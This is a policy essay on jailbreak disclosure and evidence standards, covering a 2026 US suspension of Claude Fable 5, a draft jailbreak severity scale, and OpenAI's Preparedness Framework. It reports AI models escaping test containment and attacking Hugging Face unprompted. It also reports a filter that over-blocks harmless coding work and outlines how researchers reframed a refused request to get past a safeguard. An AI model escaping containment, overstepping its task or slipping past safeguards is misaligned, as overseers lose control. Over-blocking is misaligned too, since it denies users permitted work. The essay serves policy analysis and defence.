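On one of the four measures in Anthropic's draft severity scale, a cybersecurity jailbreak scores zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential and the maximum if it is public. This makes sense because more attackers can use a public method. But under a published-evidence requirement, a developer would have to let a jailbreak become more severe on this scale before acting on it.

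### Few disclosures give enough dates

To measure the evidence lag for a jailbreak, an outsider needs to know when someone first used it and when the developer deployed a fix. The dates it was reported and published would show which stage took longest. Public accounts rarely give all four dates.

Barton-Cooper's report to SpaceXAI is one of the examples with clearer dates. Several others come from the weeks around the launches of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes reports that researchers at Amazon and other companies had jailbroken Fable 5 within days of its release. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (2026), from Mozilla's AI bug bounty programme 0DIN, mentions another jailbreak, published by a jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator, and says 0DIN had 11 more. The UK AI Security Institute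 found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing up to the launch of GPT-5.6, according to OpenAI's safety report on the model, as summarised by the security vendor Penligent (2026).

The table is a partial list, and a blank means that these accounts give no date:

| Jailbreak | Found | Reported to the developer | Fixed | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreak sent to SpaceXAI | | October 2025 | | By August 3, 2026 (existence only) |
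| Cybersecurity jailbreak of Fable 5 by researchers at Amazon | By June 12, 2026 | | | By June 26, 2026 (existence only) |
| Jailbreak of Fable 5 by Pliny the Liberator | | | | Between June 9 and 12, 2026 |
| Eleven jailbreaks of Fable 5 held by 0DIN | By June 12, 2026 | | | 2026 (number only) |
| Universal cybersecurity jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 | Before launch | | | July 9, 2026 (existence only) |

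None of the five cases has a date for the fix, so the evidence lag cannot be calculated. Only the first has dates for both the report and publication, which were nine to ten months apart. That gap is weak evidence of how quickly SpaceXAI acted, because Barton-Cooper chose when to write about the case and the company may have fixed the jailbreak at any point or not at all.

The fixes without dates may have been quick. The UK testers, for example, had extensive early access to GPT-5.6 and developed some attacks within hours, so OpenAI had a chance to fix them before the public could use the model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, a member of the institute describes finding jailbreaks, reporting them and working on fixes with OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes inviting researchers to attack a filter that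 the company had not yet released.

Private testing before launch is probably the safest time to find a jailbreak, because no customer is exposed to the weakness. Under a published-evidence requirement, the developer could not change a filter based on these tests. The developer would have to launch the model with a known weakness or delay the launch until someone published the attack.

### How much known evidence is unpublished

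0DIN buys jailbreaks and other AI flaws from researchers and passes them to the affected companies. In August 2026, 0DIN's *Public Disclosures* listed 92 public entries and 767 hidden ones, so 89% were unpublished. A public entry typically gives the general kind of attack, a severity rating and a test score. The companies can use the hidden reports to fix their systems, but they could not cite them under a published-evidence requirement.

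These 767 entries show that a developer can receive far more evidence than the public sees. The count comes from one collection and does not measure how many jailbreaks exist or still work. Some entries may describe minor problems or duplicate methods that others have published.

0DIN sells its customers what it calls "hundreds of days of early access" to the hidden entries, so it has a commercial reason to publish slowly. The hypothetical 111-day timeline in the first section allows 60 days for publication. If publication took 200 days, the lag would rise to 251 days. Customers could protect their systems in the meantime, but organisations that had not paid would not know about the attack.

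The same business gives 0DIN a reason to publicize the jailbreaks it holds. It reports that 130 of them worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5, and calls the last figure a minimum because the suspension of Fable 5 interrupted its tests. The decline is encouraging, but 0DIN used known attacks. Developers may have trained newer models to resist many of them, and a skilled attacker would look for new ones.

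The comparison does show that a tester can publish useful results without publishing the attacks. FAR.AI does something similar in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which estimates how much a low-effort attacker would need to spend to find a universal jailbreak. The estimates range from $58 for the weakest model to more than $14,000 for the two strongest, in which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak. Some of the successful attacks used parts that anyone could find in about fifteen minutes of searching, so much of the method was already public even where the complete jailbreak was not.

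### Sending one report to several companies

Jailbreaks often work on models from more than one company, but whoever finds one normally has to contact each company separately. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) called for standard reports, legal protection for researchers and a shared system for passing reports on. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 existing reporting systems. Only three allowed anonymous reports, and the forms ranged from seven to 53 fields. Only two asked whether the finder had already made the flaw public or was about to, although the people who handle reports consider this critical for deciding what to fix first.

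Longpre and colleagues also found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors. Some developers may share them privately. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged an information-sharing agreement between members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the forum to publish how much its members use the agreement, which it could do without revealing any attack.

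FLARE-AI, the system that Longpre and colleagues built, is meant to replace the separate forms with one. The finder answers whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone could misuse it, then sees only the relevant questions. Six fields are required. The finder can download the report or choose which developers, coordinators and databases should receive it. FLARE-AI does not keep a central copy, partly because a store of unfixed flaws would attract attackers.

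CERT/CC is one possible recipient of jailbreak reports. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC's experts will review reports, contact the affected companies when warranted, and be able to issue CVE identifiers and public notices. Under a published-evidence requirement, a developer could cite such a notice to support a new rule, and CERT/CC could keep the prompt itself secret until companies had fixed the problem.

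This is still mostly a plan. FLARE-AI came out on July 1, 2026 as a demonstration. Its developers acknowledge in Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, that it delivered reports to only a few organisations. Longpre and colleagues tried prototypes with security researchers but have not yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster fixes.

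Barton-Cooper and Gleave go further and propose a clearing house, an independent organisation that would receive jailbreaks, grade them and coordinate the response. It would tell all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, set a deadline for fixing the problem, and then help the finder publish. The developers would pay for rewards.

A common publication date could prevent some confusion. In late July 2026, the testing company Irregular told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their models had broken into outside systems during its tests. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the companies disclosed this separately over the following weeks, with Google last. This was a problem with test environments and not a jailbreak, but companies could easily end up disclosing a shared jailbreak separately too. The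 first to publish might then alert attackers while the others were still working on a fix.

The US government already has a clearing house for software flaws, called Gold Eagle. It launched on July 14, 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026). The White House (2026) says Gold Eagle receives reports from several industries, decides which are most urgent and coordinates the response. The White House announcement does not mention jailbreaks. Gold Eagle could perhaps handle them too, but its staff would need to judge AI answers about biology and chemistry as well as software.

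### Publishing the time to a fix

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want the clearing house to publish how many jailbreaks it receives for each model, how severe they are, and how long the developer takes to fix them. These figures would fill the emptiest column in the table above and could show whether waiting for published evidence slows a developer down.

The clearing house would need to define what counts as a fix. A developer can block the exact prompt in a report within minutes, but slightly altered versions may still work. A better test would be to write variations of the jailbreak and count the problem as fixed only when nearly all of them fail. The recorded fix date should be the day the fix reached the last affected product.

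Statistics on fix times also have to account for unfixed jailbreaks. If a developer receives ten reports, fixes nine in two days each and ignores the tenth for a year, its average for completed fixes is still two days. Publishing the number and age of open reports would reveal the ignored one.

### Can an outsider check secret evidence?

A trusted reviewer could test the evidence on behalf of outsiders without making the attack public:

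1. The developer or finder gives the reviewer the prompt, the model's answers and the exact test settings.
2. The reviewer repeats the attack and grades it against published criteria.
3. The reviewer publishes a notice with the date, the general kind of attack, the systems affected and the result. It includes a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the evidence file that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the file.
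4. The developer cites the notice and puts the rule into force.
5. After the fix or an agreed period, the reviewer publishes the evidence, or explains which parts are still too dangerous to release.

If the reviewer took three days, the hypothetical lag would be 54 days, compared with 51 if nobody outside checked the private evidence. An independent review seems worth the extra three days, though a developer should probably be able to act immediately on the most dangerous jailbreaks and have the evidence checked afterwards.

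This would be easier to audit than the private evidence behind CISA's KEV catalogue. The hash would also stop a developer from improving its evidence after critics challenged the rule. But users would still have to trust the reviewer, who might depend on the developers for money or access. A second reviewer could recheck a random sample of cases, and the first reviewer could publish its funding and how often it rejected a developer's evidence.

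Some evidence about biological weapons may never be safe to publish, so the last step would sometimes release very little. A student whose homework question was blocked could then learn that an attack was real, but could not judge whether the filter needed to block that question. To judge that, outsiders would also need the filter's refusal rates on different subjects.

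## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

In June 2026, the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models because of a reported jailbreak, but published no evidence for it. As a result, every customer lost access to Claude Fable 5 for almost three weeks. Much of the argument since has been about an Amazon research report that very few people have read.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
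| June 2 | The president issues an executive order under which developers can voluntarily let the government test powerful models before release |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners |
| June 12, 5:21 p.m. in Washington | Anthropic receives an export-control order covering both models |
| June 12, 9:59 p.m. | Fable 5 stops answering |
| June 26 | The government lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
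| June 30 | The government lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores Fable 5 for all users |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. The cut-off time comes from a script that Willison ran that evening, which sent Fable 5 a message about once a minute (Willison, 2026, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*).

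The order required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could use either model, even inside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. Export controls normally govern transfers of sensitive technology, but Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department stretched them to cover merely using a model.

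### The government's reasons

Officials gave several reasons for the order, mostly anonymously. On June 12, one told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos and that Anthropic had not agreed to pause the release. The same official wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within a few weeks.

Another official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The article also reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to reach the stronger model's full hacking abilities through Fable 5. The Decoder cites a source who thought the escalation may have had less to do with the security risk than with the government's poor relations with Anthropic.

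Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, gave the main on-the-record account when he answered questions in Congress in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk and not on a phone call. Asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body elsewhere in the department. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order. The bureau had used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence. Such a letter does not require the approvals that a licence application does.

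All of these reasons could be true, but they need different evidence. Someone can check a jailbreak claim by repeating the jailbreak. If the government's own systems were too weak, keeping the model offline might have been sensible even after Anthropic fixed the jailbreak. A company's attitude may affect how much officials trust it to fix a problem, but it is poor evidence that the problem is dangerous. The government lifted the controls after Anthropic changed its filter, so the jailbreak was probably at least an important part of the decision.

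### Anthropic's reply and the Amazon report

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the day of the order, Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. It said the government had provided only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, already known software flaws, which it said other public models could find without any jailbreak.

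Anthropic may not have been certain that it had seen the evidence behind the order. In an early version of its statement, which Willison copied, Anthropic wrote that it had reviewed "the report". The current version refers to a report "that we believe is the basis" of the order. By June 30, Anthropic was describing it as a report by Amazon researchers.

The two sides also disagree about how Anthropic behaved before the order. A source close to the company told Fox Business that the first call contained no details, only a request to take the model down within 90 minutes, and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything. Officials complain that Anthropic would not pause the release. Both accounts may be accurate, since Anthropic could have refused to pause the release and still been willing to fix the model.

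Amazon has not published the report. A spokesperson told Fox Business that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it keeps those discussions private. The best outside description comes from Katie Moussouris, a security expert who helped write the international standards for disclosing software flaws. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris writes that she read the report at Anthropic's request and was apparently the only outside expert to have done so.

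Amazon's researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused a direct request to look for security problems. It complied when the researchers presented the job as ordinary repair work, and they then turned its answers into test scripts through several manual steps. Moussouris considers this normal defensive work and thinks it should never have led to export controls.

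In the blog post, Moussouris says the request did not bypass the safeguards. But in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, Moussouris says the researchers were trying to bypass them, and that the scripts could be developed into working demonstrations of an attack. The technique probably did get past a safeguard, but whether it gave the researchers anything dangerous is more important.

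Moussouris signed an open letter asking the Commerce Department to lift the order, and so is not a neutral judge of it. But Moussouris also sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, and told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying for the review (quoted in Willison, 2026).

### What rests on Anthropic's word

| Claim | Who supports it |
|---|---|
| The Commerce Department restricted both models on June 12 | Anthropic, an unnamed US official and Kessler's testimony |
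| Researchers got Fable 5 to do work it had refused when asked directly | Anthropic and Moussouris |
| The government at first gave only verbal evidence | Anthropic |
| Weaker models could find the same flaws | Anthropic's tests |
| The new filter blocks the technique in over 99% of cases | Anthropic |
| CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extremely strong | Anthropic |

Some secondary accounts make the evidence sound more independent than it is. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* states that CAISI verified the 99% figure. In its post, Anthropic says only that CAISI tested the safeguards and agreed they were strong.

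Anthropic's defence depends mostly on its tests of weaker models. It reports that many of them, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws as Fable 5. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

If these results are right, the report did not show Fable 5 giving an attacker anything new. The same technique might still have found harder flaws in other code. Researchers often test with known or planted flaws so that they know the correct answers, and weaker models can find many flaws of that kind. To settle the question, someone would have to try the technique on flaws that only Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic says the technique did not expose any abilities unique to Mythos, but it has not published such a test.

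### The new filter

Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report. The company says that in the few cases the classifier misses, the answer may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

Amazon helped with the repair. Amy Herzog, head of security at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, writes in *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that Amazon's testers worked with Anthropic on the safeguards and that the result further reduces the risk of misuse. AWS also sells access to Fable 5, so it had an interest in restoring access to the model as well as in making it safe.

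Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. The first prediction seems too pessimistic if the 99% figure is right. The second was largely correct, because Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that users complained about restricted coding tasks within days of the model's return. Anthropic has not published how many more requests the classifier flagged, so outsiders cannot weigh this drawback against the benefit.

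Anthropic has not said when it finished the classifier, but the known dates set a rough upper limit on the evidence lag. If Amazon's researchers first used the technique after the public release, they did so between June 9 and June 12. The classifier was in place when Fable 5 returned on July 1, so the lag was at most 19 to 22 days. The public could have used the technique on only the first three or four of those days, because the model was offline for the rest.

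### How the safety margin works

Fable 5 refused the researchers' direct request partly because of its "safety margin", the band of probably harmless requests that Anthropic blocks on purpose. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups and sets the filter differently for each:

| Group | Example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing an attack on a software flaw, which professional testers also do | Block until Anthropic can verify who is asking |
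| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a margin |
| Benign | Debugging or installing patches | Allow, though the filter blocks some by mistake |

Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 1 for how dangerous it looks. It blocks everything above 0.6 without a margin, and everything above 0.3 with a wide one. An attacker disguises a request for help with malicious software, lowering its score from 0.75 to 0.55. The request now gets through if there is no margin, but the wide margin still blocks it.

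If a programmer's request to check some code scores 0.4, the wide margin blocks it even though it is harmless. If the programmer rewords the request and the score falls to 0.2, it gets through. That is technically a jailbreak, but it only produces an answer that the narrower filter would have allowed. Anthropic puts the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by June 30 in this minor category, which it distinguishes from narrow harmful jailbreaks, which unlock one dangerous behaviour, and from universal ones.

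The exploit code in Amazon's report does not clearly belong in the minor category. Anthropic's July list puts exploit development under high-risk dual use, and the company says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. Anthropic could reply that an exploit any small model can write is harmless in practice. That may be true, but it would mean the danger depends on the particular exploit, and Anthropic classifies all exploit development as high-risk.

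A developer expects most of the requests it blocks as a safety margin to be harmless, so it cannot cite an attack for each one. It could cite research showing that classifiers miss some disguised requests to justify having some margin. Under a strict published-evidence requirement, however, that research would not justify blocking a programmer's harmless question. Without the margin, Fable 5 might have answered the researchers' first request, and there would have been much less to report as a jailbreak.

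A cautious developer that blocks harmless requests as a safety margin can look careless, because the more of them it blocks, the more ways there are to get past its filter without doing anything dangerous. If governments respond to every reported bypass in the same way, companies have a reason to block less.

### Scoring a jailbreak

Anthropic argued that governments and developers had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. In early July it published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale scores a jailbreak on four axes:

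| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The answers match an expert's work or greatly speed up experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single flaw | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attacker needs skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
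| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | Anyone can find it online |

The assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* that the company's examples include a publicly shared prompt, rated CJS-4, that disables safety behaviour across many kinds of attack. A common database attack copied from online tutorials is rated CJS-0.

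If the capability gain is zero, the assessor stops and records CJS-0. The other three scores then make no difference, even if the technique is public and works every time. This seems reasonable, because useless help is still useless when it is easy to get. But it makes the line between a gain of zero and a gain of one very important.

The CJS level of Amazon's finding depends heavily on the capability gain. If weaker models could do everything in the report, as Anthropic says, the gain is zero and the finding is CJS-0. If the technique gave access to the model's full hacking abilities, as Fox Business reported, the gain would be high and the technique's simplicity would raise the level further. An assessor would have to decide which account was right before the scale could help.

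Assessors can use their judgement to raise the provisional level but never to lower it. They might raise it because the model revealed a serious, previously unknown flaw in widely used software, because no fix is likely soon, or because the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another. It is unclear whether they can also raise a finding that stopped at zero.

This rule keeps a company from calculating a high score and then explaining it away, but not from scoring the axes too low. A published-evidence requirement would also work against the rule, because an assessor who raises a level may be relying on a threat model that no published attack yet supports.

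### Why the date matters

The first axis explains why a jailbreak that finds the Log4Shell flaw would have been serious in December 2021 but scores zero today. The model does the same thing in both cases, but the attacker's alternatives have changed. Anthropic's example assumes that no other tool could find the flaw in 2021.

A CJS level therefore needs a date, and a developer should rescore old jailbreaks periodically. Rescoring would give critics of a filter a useful argument for removing it, because they could accept that the original evidence was good and still show that the blocked help is now widely available.

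Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools also has a drawback, because those tools include other AI models. In July 2026, FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reported that Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood its tests, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each jailbroken for under $300. If an assessor counts a cheaply jailbroken rival as an existing tool, a jailbreak of Fable 5 that provides the same help adds little and scores low. Every developer could then point to the least protected model on the market to justify a low score. The score would be a poor measure of the danger all the models create together, even though it fairly estimated what one more jailbreak adds.

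### Who should own the scale

Anthropic helped write a scale that it will use to judge its own models. Resilient Cyber argues that people will doubt such a scale just as they doubt a software company's ratings of its own flaws, and would prefer an independent body such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security standards. Its author is a founding member of OWASP's competing system for scoring AI flaws, and acknowledges the bias. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that developers have reason to understate severity, but they support the draft scale and want other companies to help extend it to dangers such as biological weapons.

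Resilient Cyber also criticises the scale because none of its four axes covers what the jailbroken model is connected to. The same technique is far more dangerous against a model that can change a company's live systems than against one that answers customers' questions. CVSS, the score for software flaws, had a similar weakness, which is partly why CISA now bases its deadlines on exposure and known attacks.

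In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry body, proposed its own system for rating jailbreaks. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*, compares it to CVSS and lists its criteria as capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These closely match the first three axes of Anthropic's draft. A shared system should make companies' ratings easier to compare, but the companies would still be judging themselves.

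### What a published-evidence requirement would have changed

Under a strict requirement for published evidence, the government could not have issued its order on June 12, because Amazon's report was private. Customers would have kept Fable 5, with little harm if Anthropic is right about the weaker models. If the officials were right, attackers could have used the technique to get help from one of the world's most capable hacking models until somebody published the evidence.

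The requirement would also have delayed Anthropic's new classifier, which was based on the same private report. The delay might have been short, because Fortune (2026) was quoting Moussouris's blog post by June 15, and a lenient reader could accept that post as a published demonstration. But Moussouris wrote the post to oppose the order, and without the order the report might have stayed private for much longer.

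The test for acting early, *p* × *H* > *C*, sets different thresholds for the order and the filter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that suspending the model costs its users $20 million a day, while a narrow filter costs them $200,000 a day in wrongly blocked requests. If the threat is real, either measure would prevent $40 million of harm a day. The suspension is then worthwhile only if the chance that the threat is real is above 50%, while the filter is worthwhile at any chance above 0.5%.

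Suppose attackers could get 95% of the same help from weaker models. Either measure would then prevent only $2 million of harm a day. The suspension could not be worthwhile even if the threat were certain, while the filter would break even if the threat were 10% likely. The government therefore needed much better evidence for its order than Anthropic needed for its classifier, especially evidence of what weaker models could do.

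That evidence did not have to be public. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Anthropic told officials the jailbreak was simple and would work with other models. CAISI, which already had an agreement to test Anthropic's models before release, could have checked this by repeating Amazon's work on Fable 5 and several weaker models. It could then have published the result without the method.

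If officials thought even a few days of access was too dangerous, they could have ordered a pause that would end automatically unless CAISI confirmed the threat. If the review were limited to three days, as in the earlier example, a false alarm would have kept Fable 5 offline until about June 15 instead of July 1.

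## How OpenAI and Google DeepMind decide which dangers to track

The dispute over Fable 5 concerned a jailbreak that researchers had already carried out. AI developers also have to decide which dangers to prepare for before they cause harm. OpenAI and Google DeepMind do this with capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards. Neither company waits for an attack, but OpenAI generally wants to be able to measure a danger before it commits to safeguards.

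### OpenAI's five tests

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only harm on a very large scale, meaning thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The second version, dated April 15, 2025, sets five tests for the dangers that the company will follow most closely:

1. Plausible: OpenAI can identify a chain of causes leading from an advanced AI model to severe harm.
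2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of a model's abilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: there is a plausible threat model in which the harm reaches the scale described above.
4. Net new: nobody could cause the same harm, at the same scale and cost, with the tools of about 2021 and no advanced AI.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm at once, or would have no feasible way to put it right.

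A danger that meets all five criteria becomes a Tracked Category. The three Tracked Categories are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, which means a model's ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes them as areas where the company already has mature tests and safeguards.

Each Tracked Category has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model is High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model is Critical if it could open an unprecedented route to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards even while developing it. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes recommendations, but the company's leaders make the final decision.

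A danger that fails one of OpenAI's criteria for tracking may become a Research Category. OpenAI studies it, tries to develop tests for it and may track it later. The 2025 list contains long-range autonomy, sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on tests), the ability to survive and replicate without human help, the undermining of safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI gives a "potential response" to each but sets no High or Critical thresholds for them.

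The first version of OpenAI's framework tracked persuasion, but in 2025 the company decided that it did not fit the definition of severe harm and placed it in neither group. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI now relies on usage rules and investigations of misuse to address persuasion.

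The "net new" test is almost the opposite of a published-evidence requirement. A danger passes only if existing tools cannot already cause it, so there will rarely be a past disaster to cite. A researcher could still publish a demonstration, but doing so for a biological weapon would be very dangerous.

### Biological weapons and long-range autonomy

OpenAI does not publish a verdict on each test for each danger. The table partly reconstructs its reasoning from the framework:

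| Test | Help with biological weapons | Long-range autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes: a model could guide a novice through making a known threat | Yes: a model could carry out a cyberattack without human direction |
| Measurable | Yes, through questions about laboratory work | Not well enough |
| Severe | Yes: the worst cases could kill millions | Probably, if the model also has a dangerous skill such as hacking |
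| Net new | Yes, if the model helps much more than the tools of 2021 | Probably |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes: society has few defences against a new disease | Depends on what the model does |
| Result | Tracked Category | Research Category |

OpenAI rates a model High for biology if it gives meaningful help to someone with only basic technical training who wants to create a known biological or chemical threat. Testing this directly would mean asking novices to build weapons, so OpenAI tests models on related skills. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a safety report on a coding model, describes four of these tests. One has 108 questions about fixing mistakes in published laboratory procedures, and every model scored below the median expert's 42%. Another has 350 virology questions, and every model beat the median expert's 22.1%.

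OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for biology despite these mixed results. It also counts refusals as successes when judging whether a model has crossed a threshold. If a model answered 50 of 100 questions correctly and refused another 30, OpenAI would count 80 successes. Otherwise, a model trained to decline dangerous questions could appear less capable than it is.

Outsiders can read the scores but cannot repeat all the tests, because OpenAI keeps some of the questions secret. Publishing them would let future models learn the answers. The evidence is therefore mostly private test results with public summaries, which would meet a published-evidence requirement only if the requirement were read leniently.

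Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as those needed for a cyberattack, without human direction. Until April 2025, OpenAI tracked it as part of a broader category called model autonomy. The company then split up that category and kept only self-improvement as a Tracked Category, explaining that the threat models for the rest were not "sufficiently mature". Long-range autonomy also seems to fit both of OpenAI's general reasons for having Research Categories: some dangers need more study before anyone can measure them rigorously, and others do no direct harm but could weaken the safeguards against something else.

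### How "measurable" can delay a safeguard

GPT-5.3-Codex, launched in February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. It had passed three sets of tests, covering professional-level hacking puzzles, flaws in real web applications, and attacks on a simulated network. OpenAI considers passing all three necessary but not sufficient for the High level. It had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but it could not rule this out, so it applied its safeguards against misuse. Anthropic has also acted on risks that it could not rule out.

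Under OpenAI's framework, a High rating for cybersecurity also calls for safeguards against misalignment, which is when a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The safeguards apply when OpenAI uses the model on a large scale inside the company. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of launching GPT-5.3-Codex without them. OpenAI replied that it needed them only if the model also had long-range autonomy, which the model "did not demonstrate". But the company said it had no definitive way to assess long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and its experts' judgement.

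OpenAI applied one set of safeguards to the model because it could not rule out a danger, but left out another set for the same model because its tests had not shown a danger. Some of this difference may be justified, since the model had passed every cybersecurity test, whereas OpenAI says the substitute tests did not show long-range autonomy. The Midas Project answered that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

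The framework's wording partly supports each side. Its list of safeguards for a High cybersecurity rating does not mention autonomy, but its description of the danger does. OpenAI conceded that the wording was ambiguous. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 changes, had already noted the problem and called it unclear whether or when OpenAI would test for the Research Categories.

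By February 2026, long-range autonomy had been a Research Category for almost ten months. OpenAI considered it serious enough to study but had not set a level of autonomy that would trigger a safeguard. A deadline could limit this kind of delay. If OpenAI had given itself six months to develop a good test, and had then treated any model it was unsure about as autonomous, GPT-5.3-Codex would probably have needed the extra safeguards.

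In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from the systems meant to contain them during a test of their hacking ability. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that safety experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had followed its rules on misalignment safeguards.

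In the break-in, models carried out a real attack that nobody had asked for, 15 months after OpenAI called the threat models for autonomy immature. The attack does not show that OpenAI misjudged GPT-5.3-Codex in February, because at least one of the models involved was unreleased and OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test.

### Dangers that nobody has named

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, objects in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the framework covers only threats OpenAI can name and measure. The first version had a category for "unknown unknowns", which OpenAI removed in 2025. The company can revise the framework if a new kind of danger appears, but by then the danger is already known. Mowshowitz argues that listing threats one at a time may work for today's models but will fail against a model that can find routes to harm people have not thought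 of.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* takes the opposite view of this change, arguing that the old category never made sense and that OpenAI ignored it anyway. That criticism seems fair, because a category with no description gives staff nothing to test and no clear reason to stop a particular release. The commentary also credits the new version with treating misalignment inside the company much more seriously than the old one, which had only one sentence on it.

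A footnote in the framework partly answers thezvi. OpenAI accepts there that it may need significant safeguards against harms "that have never been realized", so it clearly rejects the idea that every safeguard must cite a past attack. But the footnote helps only with dangers that OpenAI can already describe, and it gives no guidance for cases where a plausible danger has no good test.

When a danger has no good test, thezvi suggests that OpenAI track it anyway, rely on a qualitative assessment for now, and treat a model as High if OpenAI suspects it might be. This would remove most of the delay caused by the "measurable" requirement, but it would also produce more false alarms. Outsiders would also find the decisions harder to check, because a suspicion is much harder to dispute than a published score and threshold.

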